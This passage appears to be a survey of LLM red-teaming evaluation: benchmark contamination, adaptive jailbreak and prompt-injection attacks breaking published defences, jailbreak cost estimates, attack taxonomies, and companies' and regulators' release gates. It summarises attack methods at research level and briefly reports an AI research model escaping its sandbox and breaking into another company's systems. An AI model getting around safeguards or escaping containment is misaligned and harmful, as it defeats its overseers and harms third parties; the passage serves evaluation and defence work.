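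The other five models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2. On StrongREJECT, a third collection not used to design the method, the average rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

A model's original score barely predicted its score after the rewrite. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest ASR on the original HarmBench prompts and the highest on the rewritten ones. In the ImageNet replication, by contrast, the models largely kept their order. Some of the change in the HarmBench ranking is probably due to chance, because the rewritten scores are fairly close together and each is based on about 200 prompts.

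Using GPT-5.1 both to rewrite prompts and to judge replies is a weakness, because if it misclassified a rewrite as keeping the harmful aim, it might make the same mistake about the reply. Golchin and Wetter did, however, compare its ratings with human ones. Moshood and colleagues found that about half of their apparent failures came from rewordings that had lost the harmful intent. But even if half of Golchin and Wetter's successes were false, the average ASR on AdvBench would still have risen more than tenfold.

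Memorisation of the old prompts could explain part of the rise. If so, any rewording should raise the ASR, even one that keeps the alarming words, but Golchin and Wetter did not test such a rewording. Memorisation is probably not the main cause, since ten models from eight developers all ended up with ASRs between 70% and 96% on the two collections. They could all have trained on the same public prompts, but it would be surprising if they had all learned so little else.

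Golchin and Wetter think the models rely on alarming words to decide what to refuse. If so, the models should also refuse harmless requests that contain such words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Separate results for the two changes would also help, because moving a request into a game world alters much more than its vocabulary. Attackers have long hidden requests in stories and games, so the rewrite may simply be a stronger attack, and Golchin and Wetter later use it as one.

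The last two explanations overlap, since removing alarming words is a good way to attack a model that relies on them. Under all three, the low ASR on the original prompts did not extend to prompts with the same aims but different wording. Which explanation is right matters when a developer repairs the suite, because new prompts in the old style would expose a model that had memorised the old ones, but a model that relies on alarming words would pass again.

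### Subtracting the change in a second model

For *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, a 2026 preprint, Wedd wrote 60 new prompts for a private collection in March of that year, so models released earlier could not have trained on them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, complied with 15.3% of the AdvBench prompts and 98.3% of the new ones. The new prompts might just be harder to resist, so Wedd tried to isolate memorisation by also testing a comparison model, Nemotron-3-nano-30B, which complied with 43.3% of the AdvBench prompts and 76.7% of the new ones.

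A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in the comparison model from the change in the suspect one:

(98.3 − 15.3) − (76.7 − 43.3) = 83.0 − 33.4 ≈ 50 percentage points.

Wedd attributes 33 points to the new prompts' greater difficulty and considers the other 50 consistent with contamination. This split assumes that without contamination both models' results would have changed by the same amount.

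That is hard to believe here, because the two sets of prompts have so little in common. AdvBench prompts are short, direct requests. The new ones put the model in charge of robots and machinery, and many break a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or disguise it in technical language. Nemotron may handle such scenarios better than Qwen3-8B, and the calculation would count that as contamination. If Nemotron had also trained on AdvBench, the calculation would instead understate contamination.

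Comparing the rises in percentage points is also misleading, because Nemotron began at 43.3% and could have risen by at most 56.7 points, which is less than Qwen3-8B's rise. The contrast between the models also holds in odds, which have no upper limit. The odds of compliance rose about 330-fold for Qwen3-8B and about fourfold for Nemotron.

The measurements are unreliable. A program searched each reply for typical refusal phrases and counted a reply without them as compliance. Its agreement with a language model judge was little better than chance. When another model, Qwen3.5, returned empty replies to 11 of 28 prompts, the program counted all 11 as compliance and gave an attack success rate of 46.4% instead of 7.1%. Wedd argues that such errors cancel out when the same program scores both sets, but that is true only if it errs equally often on both. It may not, because a model controlling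 a robot could decline by choosing a safe action, without using any of the typical phrases.

The samples are also small, with 30 AdvBench prompts for Nemotron. If the prompts were independent, a 95% interval for the 50-point estimate would run from about 27 to 73 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because the new prompts come in families of ten and AdvBench has many near-duplicates.

A third model, Trinity Large Preview, complied with 36.7% of the AdvBench prompts. Its compliance rate on the new prompts is 88.1% in one of Wedd's tables and 56.7% in another. If Trinity were the comparison model, the estimate for Qwen3-8B would be 32 points using the first figure and 63 using the second.

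A separate report from Wedd's research programme, Failure First, more cautiously calls the evidence for overfitting inconclusive and uses the term "sophistication gap" instead. It reports an attack success rate of only 3.3% for Qwen3-8B on AdvBench. It also describes an earlier set of 15 new prompts, none of which Nemotron complied with, so the choice of new prompts can reverse the result for that model.

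### Matching the new prompts to the old

Guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot, show a similar pattern, but the comparison has a similar flaw. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, but it started at 56.2%. The public set seems to include hundreds of harmless prompts, whereas nearly all the new ones are attacks, so a guardrail that blocks very little would lose accuracy even if it had memorised nothing. The new attacks are also subtler. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the vendor database, which an honest supplier might also ask. Young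 acknowledges that the drop does not prove contamination.

A fair comparison needs new prompts that match the old ones in format, subject and difficulty. For AdvBench, Failure First recommends direct requests in the same style with content that no public test contains. A developer can check the match by running both sets on a model trained before the old prompts came out. That model cannot have trained on either set, so it should do about equally well on both if the sets match.

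A suite's developers can split one pool of prompts at random, as Kaggle does with its test sets, and publish only half. If a model then scores much better on the published half, the difference must come from exposure to it. MLCommons could make this comparison with AILuminate, because it drew its practice and confidential prompts from one pool.

But even when the new prompts match the old ones perfectly, comparing them can miss some of the inflation. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing the halves would not have revealed any inflation. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned how MuSR questions work rather than how to reason better, although Olmo 3 had scored near chance on that test before the training. With MBPP,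 a coding test, training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and by 9 on the other.

A model could learn the style of a red-team suite in the same way. It would then refuse new prompts in that style but still comply with harmful requests that look different. So the gap between matched old and new prompts is best treated as a lower bound on how much the old score is inflated. Prompts in another style can reveal more of the inflation, but it is then hard to rule out that a difference in difficulty explains some of the gap.

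### Carrying attacks across generations

Researchers can also compare attacks made for an earlier generation of a model with attacks made for the current one. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) does this for four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. For each generation, an evolutionary search started from HarmBench's 400 harmful behaviours and varied the disguise and encoding of the requests. It kept the best attack it found for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra then replayed each generation's attacks on the other three.

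| ASR | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts, unchanged | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Attacks evolved against that model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. In the first version of the paper, Mitra took low transfer to Gemma 4 as a sign that its safety gains were general. That version counted every non-refusal as a success. The November 2026 revision counts only harmful replies, and by that measure attacks rarely transfer between any two generations, succeeding 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Even Gemma 1, which Google released long before these attacks existed, resisted more than 90% of the attacks evolved against its successors. Low transfer therefore mainly shows that each attack suits the model it evolved against, and Mitra now considers it weaker evidence of general gains.

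The fresh attacks are better evidence that Gemma 4's gains extend beyond earlier attacks. The search could look for Gemma 4's own weaknesses, yet it succeeded only about a third as often as it had against Gemma 3. The improvement was uneven. ASR fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime, but only from 80% to 53% for misinformation.

All these figures are rough. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, so no difference between two models could reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so safety training was not the only thing that changed. In a small sample, a larger judge model gave the same label to 74% of the replies that the original judge had labelled harmful.

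The unchanged HarmBench prompts in the table show the same rise at Gemma 3 and fall afterwards, which contradicts Mitra's claim that a static benchmark would have missed them. But the old prompts were much less useful for judging how vulnerable a model was. A developer who had stored the attacks evolved against Gemma 3 and used them as a gate for Gemma 4 would have measured an ASR of 2.4%, about a fifth of what a fresh search found.

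## Re-testing with attackers who adapt

Mitra's fresh search did better against Gemma 4 than the stored attacks because it could react to the model. Security researchers have long tested defences this way. They assume that an attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects the system's strength rather than the attacker's ignorance.

Machine-learning researchers took up the practice while studying adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2018) is about getting around defences against such inputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the rule that a convincing evaluation needs strong attackers who adapt to the defence. The 2025 paper adds that leading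 conferences kept publishing defences that fell to variants of simple, known attacks.

The image research also showed that training on a fixed set of altered images gives little protection once an attacker looks for new ones. Training worked better when it kept searching for new alterations, as GPT-Red's self-play does with prompts, but it still protected only against the kinds of alteration it searched for.

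### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported an attack success rate (ASR) near zero, using either stored attacks or automated searches that were weak or not designed for the defence. For example, MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had an ASR of 2% on the stored attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents doing office work, travel booking, messaging and banking. Nasr and colleagues ran the same stored attacks on two other defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and found an ASR as low as 1%.

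Nasr and colleagues then used four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a prompt would help. The second was a language model that learned by reinforcement from a score for each attempt. The third kept the most promising attacks and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

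| Defence | What it does | ASR after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
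| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with and without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

A release gate based on the stored attacks would have passed most of these defences. The three that train the model on attacks most closely resemble tuning a model to pass a suite, and they did no better than the rest. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a defence which stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat with new attacks.

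The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on the benchmarks from its own original evaluation. Some attackers also had more information than an outsider normally would. Against the filters, the automated search could see how confident the filter was that it had found an attack. But the contestants broke every defence they faced with only limited information. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%, though the comparison is uneven because it pits hundreds of people against one program.

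Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so unreliable judges are unlikely to explain the results. Developers usually combine several defences, but the researchers mostly tested each one alone. When they combined filters, their attacks still got through. They wanted to know whether an attacker with ample resources could break each defence, not how much effort it would take, so the table does not show whether a defence took minutes or a week to break.

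### New attacks on an improved model

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already found a similar gap in a commercial model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which it published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agent hijacking is CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task.

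The new version resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor, so a developer relying on those attacks would have seen clear progress. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, to develop attacks specifically for this model. They used a random selection of the office tasks for development and kept the rest for the test. On the held-out tasks, the strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

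The held-out tasks matter because testers can pick an attack that worked by chance, just as developers can pick a checkpoint that scored well by chance. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so they did not depend on details of the office tasks. The new model's improvement against the old attacks was real, but it did not extend to attacks written for that model.

Google found the same with Gemini and published the details in a white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. According to Google DeepMind's summary, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), several defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks. But spotlighting and self-reflection (in which a model checks for signs of an attack) became much less effective against attacks that adapted to them. Google DeepMind concluded that testing a defence only on static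 attacks gives "a false sense of security".

Google then trained Gemini on attacks from its own automated red-teaming system. This lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks, though Google DeepMind cautions that no model is immune. As with GPT-Red, part of any improvement Google measures with the same system may not carry over to other attacks.

### How many attempts?

An adaptive attacker improves with practice, so an ASR means little without an attempt budget, the number of tries allowed per scenario. Even an attacker who repeats the same prompt benefits from more tries, because a model's responses vary. CAISI tried each attack 25 times across five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful program or emailing out a security code. The average ASR rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

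That rise is smaller than it would be if every case were equally easy to break. With a 57% chance of success on each independent try, 25 tries would almost certainly break every case. A fifth of the cases held, so the chance of success must have varied widely between cases. The figures would fit, for instance, if 80% of the cases broke 71% of the time and the rest never did. But a case that held for all 25 tries may still be breakable, since that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 11% per try.

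The average also hides differences in harm. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and attacks succeeded far more often on some than on others. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately, since a low attack success rate on a very harmful task may matter more than a high one on a trivial task.

Attackers who revise their prompts can gain much more from repeated attempts. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared automated attackers on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and counted a scenario as broken if an attacker succeeded at least once within its budget. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained beforehand with reinforcement learning, broke 42.6% of the scenarios on the first attempt and 87.4% within 100 attempts. Another attacker started with a stock prompt that broke 10.4% and, by revising it, broke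 67.0% within 529 attempts.

The same model could therefore have an ASR of 10% or 87%, depending on the attacker and the budget, so a gate needs to specify both. A larger budget does not always raise the ASR much, though. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the stock prompt succeeded in 4.1% of the scenarios on the first attempt, and hundreds of adaptive attempts raised that only to 6.2%.

Giving each attacker the same number of attempts can also be unfair, because some attempts take more computing than others. A third attacker, PIMiner, used about 14 seconds of GPU time per attempt, compared with 0.6 for the method that Damianakis and Psounis developed. One PIMiner attempt therefore took as much GPU time as about 24 of theirs. In their main comparison, Damianakis and Psounis gave attackers equal amounts of computing, counting what was used to train each attacker as well as to run it.

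### What it costs to break a model

A test can also report its result as the cost of a successful attack. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak is worth more to an attacker than a single harmful answer because it can be reused.

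They broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model. The headline figure is the amount they spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 (63 found) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 found). They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Real attackers need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also made a more detailed estimate. It assumes that an attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100. The expected cost is roughly

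price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works.

The estimate also discounts near-duplicates, because ten variants of one trick exploit the same weakness. The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where random search found any, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Both estimates rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, lists cyberattacks as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24. In the detailed estimate, it is the most expensive of the four, at $206, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were close variants. Either figure may help a buyer compare models, but a gate that required a minimum cost per domain would have to specify the estimation method precisely.

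For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues report a cost of more than $14,200 per domain. They tried 1,000 random combinations with no success, which by the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the share that works at about 0.3%. At or below that share, an attacker choosing at random would need more than 300 combinations on average. Some attackers could pay much less, since about a quarter would succeed within their first 100 combinations if the share were exactly 0.3%.

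Random search also found nothing on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so their figure is also more than $14,200. The figure is the same for all four models because it depends on how much Timm and colleagues searched, not on how strong the safeguards are. It would rise if they ran more tests and still found nothing.

It also assumes an attacker who picks combinations at random. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations instead, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 (385 combinations) and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (231 combinations), so an expert should need far fewer tries. The expert's combinations did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either.

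Timm and colleagues fixed every combination in advance, so none of these attacks adapted to the model. They left adaptive attacks for a later version because of the cost, but note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static ones tend to stall. The $14,200 figure is therefore least informative for the two models that did best. It also excludes the attacker's time and the work of building the tools.

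The comparison between versions is still useful. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A release gate that tested only biology would have made the problem look fully fixed.

### Which techniques the attacker tried

ASR and cost measure how easily a model breaks, but not how many kinds of attack work. Damianakis and Psounis argue that testers should also report technique coverage, the share of known attack techniques that succeed at least once. They use a taxonomy that divides prompt injections into six classes, including obfuscation, social engineering and fictional scenarios, and then into 34 techniques and 132 finer types.

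Let C be the full set of classes and S the classes that a test includes. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the model survives the best possible attacker restricted to class c. Then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C.

Worst-case robustness is the model's lowest survival rate across attack classes, so adding a class can lower it but never raise it. A test that omits the model's weakest class therefore overstates it. Suppose a model survives social engineering in 95% of scenarios, fictional framing in 90% and obfuscation in 40%. A test without obfuscation gives a worst case of 90%, when the true figure is at most 40%.

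A real attacker may do even better, because they can use more than one class of attack. If obfuscation breaks some scenarios and social engineering breaks others, an attacker who can use both will break more scenarios than with either class alone. Damianakis and Psounis say that real injections typically combine techniques from two classes, and that the usual agent benchmarks include only two to four of the six classes.

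An attacker that is free to choose any technique won't necessarily find the class of attack the model is weakest against. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, survival fell to 36%. An ideal general attacker would have found that technique and done at least as well, so the 60% figure partly reflected the attacker's poor choices.

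Their own attacker, AutoPI, addresses this by having a language model write an injection for each of the 132 types in the taxonomy and revise the ones that fail. In another mode, AutoPI skips the taxonomy and keeps revising one stock prompt. They compared both modes with earlier attackers on Qwen3.6-35B.

| Attacker | Attempts allowed per scenario | ASR (share of scenarios) | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
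|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 87.4% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 |
| AutoPI, revising one prompt | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |

A third earlier attacker, AutoDojo, covered 21 techniques but does not run on AgentDojo's hardest tasks. The trade-off is clearest in AutoPI's two modes, which used the same models and number of attempts. The mode that revised one good prompt broke more scenarios, but 99% of its successful attacks kept one of that prompt's techniques. The mode that worked through the taxonomy broke fewer scenarios, but in more ways. A developer who trained only on the attacks with the highest ASR could therefore fix a few weaknesses and miss many others.

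Damianakis and Psounis also cite ASPIRE, a separate red-teaming system with a similar trade-off. Its search for variations on known successes had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while its search for new methods had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81. In the same research, three defences removed between 7% and 19% of the vulnerabilities, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked. An attacker can therefore still have every method available after the ASR falls.

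AutoPI's lead in coverage is smaller than 31 to 22 suggests, because attackers with more successes have more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, the full version of AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI also benefits from writing its attacks from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. When they compared the attacks by similarity of wording and meaning, PIMiner's were about as varied as AutoPI's by one measure and more varied by the other. When they left out scenarios that the stock prompt could break, AutoPI's attacks were more varied by both measures.

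Technique coverage also differs from a mutation score, which counts the known defects that a suite detects. When a technique never works, the coverage figure is the same whether the model may be resisting it or the attacker may be bad at it. The taxonomy classifies injections by how an attacker builds them, not by where the model encounters them. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results. Those versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted. A suite that delivered every injection through a tool could include all 34 techniques and still miss this failure.

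### When the attacker fails

AutoPI succeeded far less often on Claude Haiku 5.5 than on Qwen, breaking only 6 of 97 scenarios with up to 529 attempts at each. Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke 5 each, and the stock prompt alone broke 4. Damianakis and Psounis report a 20% to 50% higher attack success rate for AutoPI than for its rivals on this model, but the difference is one or two scenarios.

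Haiku was the most robust model Damianakis and Psounis tested, and its static result held up fairly well. Resistance from a model's own training can apparently survive adaptive attacks, which defeated many add-on defences in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Those tests used different attackers and budgets, so the results are not directly comparable. Damianakis and Psounis did not test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

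The attacker's limits may also partly explain the failure. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write every injection, and Damianakis and Psounis did not try a stronger model. A more capable attacker, or a person, might have found attacks that it missed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once, although some models were much more resistant than others.

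With that many attempts, it is easy to succeed once against each model, so the difference in rates is more informative than the fact that every model broke. CAISI also found that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks developed against the most robust models are therefore the most useful to store, but also the most dangerous to publish. Gray Swan, which ran the contest, released 95 attacks that had broken an open model but none of the closed ones. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* explains that this made them safe to publish. Those closed models would therefore pass a gate made from the public attacks without any tuning.

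Even successful adaptive attacks become a static test once someone stores and replays them. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on Qwen and replayed each one once with three system-level defences in place. Between 2.6% and 8.3% succeeded again. They treat these rates as a lower bound because the attack tool, AutoPI, could not adapt to the defences. The defences also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

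Nasr and colleagues say that the most evaluators can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. They also warn developers not to treat the team's automated attacks as a target. Damianakis and Psounis, however, intend AutoPI's successful attacks to be used as training data. That is a sensible use, but a developer who trains on them will need a different attacker for the re-test.

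## What developers' and regulators' own gates show

A fixed test suite can block an unsafe model only if developers or regulators require models to pass it before release. Published rules require this less often than the term "release gate" suggests. Companies usually weigh red-team scores against other evidence, and they publish some scores in system cards without stating any effect on the release decision.

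### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in one of these areas until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A group of company leaders reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and judges the remaining risk, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

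OpenAI uses numerical thresholds to help decide which safeguards a model needs. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for two models it updated that August, each model exceeded three of the four "indicative thresholds" for High biological capability but neither of the two for Critical, the next level up. OpenAI therefore treated both as High. A high score on these tests means that a model is more dangerous, so the thresholds are not pass marks for refusing harmful requests.

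Refusal tests have less power to block a release. In two cases, OpenAI considered a worse score alongside other evidence and released the model. The same card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test with simulated users. OpenAI released it because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate why the results differed. A year earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that one model, gpt-5-main, scored significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be low in severity, and the company released that model too.

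OpenAI calls some newer tests "blocking". In July 2026, one of its research models escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced alignment evaluations that GPT-6 Astra models had to pass before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the full process that November. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay records of employees' coding sessions. These tests do act as gates, but OpenAI gives no pass mark for them.

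The same incident also led OpenAI to stop some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, with the company's largest planned run still on hold. A security breach and rapidly growing hacking ability prompted the pause, not a score on a red-team suite. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework.

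Anthropic also relies on judgement. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists automated tests, expert red teaming and outside assessments among the evidence on catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel biological weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It still added safeguards that restrict access to advanced biology.

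Google comes closer to a conventional gate in one area, child safety. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports that the model met the required launch thresholds there. The card does not give the thresholds or the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the test was. It reports other automated safety results only as changes from an earlier Gemini model.

### China's pass marks

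TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese national standards committee issued in February 2024, explains how companies should assess generative AI services they offer to the public. It sets three tests of the model's answers, with numerical criteria for each.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
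| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The content bank has to cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and commercial misconduct. A company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and must repeat it after an important update to the model. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the document in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but the duty to assess a service comes from binding rules that China issued in 2023.

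These pass marks are more lenient than some voluntary ones. A model can pass the content test with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, while AILuminate's highest grade allows at most one violating reply in 1,000. The comparison is rough because the two suites cover different subjects and one of China's categories includes inaccurate answers.

With a single pass mark, a model can also pass while failing completely on one risk. The bank of questions that models should refuse must cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Suppose a bank of 500 has exactly 20 questions on one risk, and a model answers all 20 but refuses the rest. A random sample of 300 will contain 12 of those 20 on average, and the model can answer up to 15 questions and still pass. It will pass about 19 times in 20.

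Tuning is an even bigger problem because the company that trains the model can also write the questions. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the model unless someone also tests it with questions its developer has not seen.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it set their own criteria for acceptable "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and agree not to go ahead with a model that does not meet them. The code does not specify a bank of test questions or a required refusal rate.

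The code does more than the Chinese document to involve outside evaluators. As summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), it requires qualified independent evaluators to assess models for systemic risk. They should get adequate access, including to the model's internal activity and to versions with the fewest safety measures. These evaluators can write tests that the developer has never trained on. But a developer doesn't need them if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

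In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how the company would meet the code and a similar Californian law. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still uses to manage the most serious risks. European law therefore adds outside scrutiny, but the release decision still rests on criteria the company chose.

### How OpenAI's tests wore out

OpenAI's system cards show what happens to individual tests over time. Its standard test for disallowed content consists of requests for material its policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, it reported that GPT-4o gave safe responses to 99.0% of standard harmful prompts and o1-preview to 99.5%. On a harder set of jailbreaks and borderline cases, the figures were about 71% and 93%.

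OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, a web page of safety results, later showed the standard set alongside a harder "challenge" set. By August 2025, OpenAI considered the standard set relatively saturated, wrote that it "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing its results. Models had therefore been scoring near the maximum on the set for at least eleven months before OpenAI announced this plan.

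Several other tests have followed the same course.

| OpenAI test | Scores near the ceiling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Standard disallowed content | 99.0% and 99.5%, September 2024 | OpenAI announced its retirement in August 2025 |
| Known jailbreaks, based on StrongREJECT | 99.5% to 99.9% for gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | OpenAI replaced it before launching GPT-5.4 in early 2026 |
| Prompt injection through connectors, search and function calls | Saturated by recent models | OpenAI dropped it in September 2026 |
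| Instruction hierarchy, with attacks from GPT-Red | 99.99% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Saturated about two months after its introduction |

The replacement for the StrongREJECT test uses attackers that adapt during a conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The injection tests stopped being useful especially quickly. OpenAI reported results on them in early August 2026, including stronger attacks through search and function calls, and retired them four weeks later. The instruction-hierarchy test checks whether users can override rules from OpenAI or from the company that built an app. OpenAI had trained its models against GPT-Red, the attacker in that test, so the quick saturation is unsurprising.

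OpenAI replaced the standard disallowed-content set with its Production Benchmarks. It had introduced these in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. The benchmarks are conversations that represent difficult examples from real use, in several languages and usually with many turns. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A language model judges the replies, and the score is the percentage that do not break OpenAI's policies. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, gives these results.

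| Safe responses (%) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
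| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Simple average | 89.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 91.8 |

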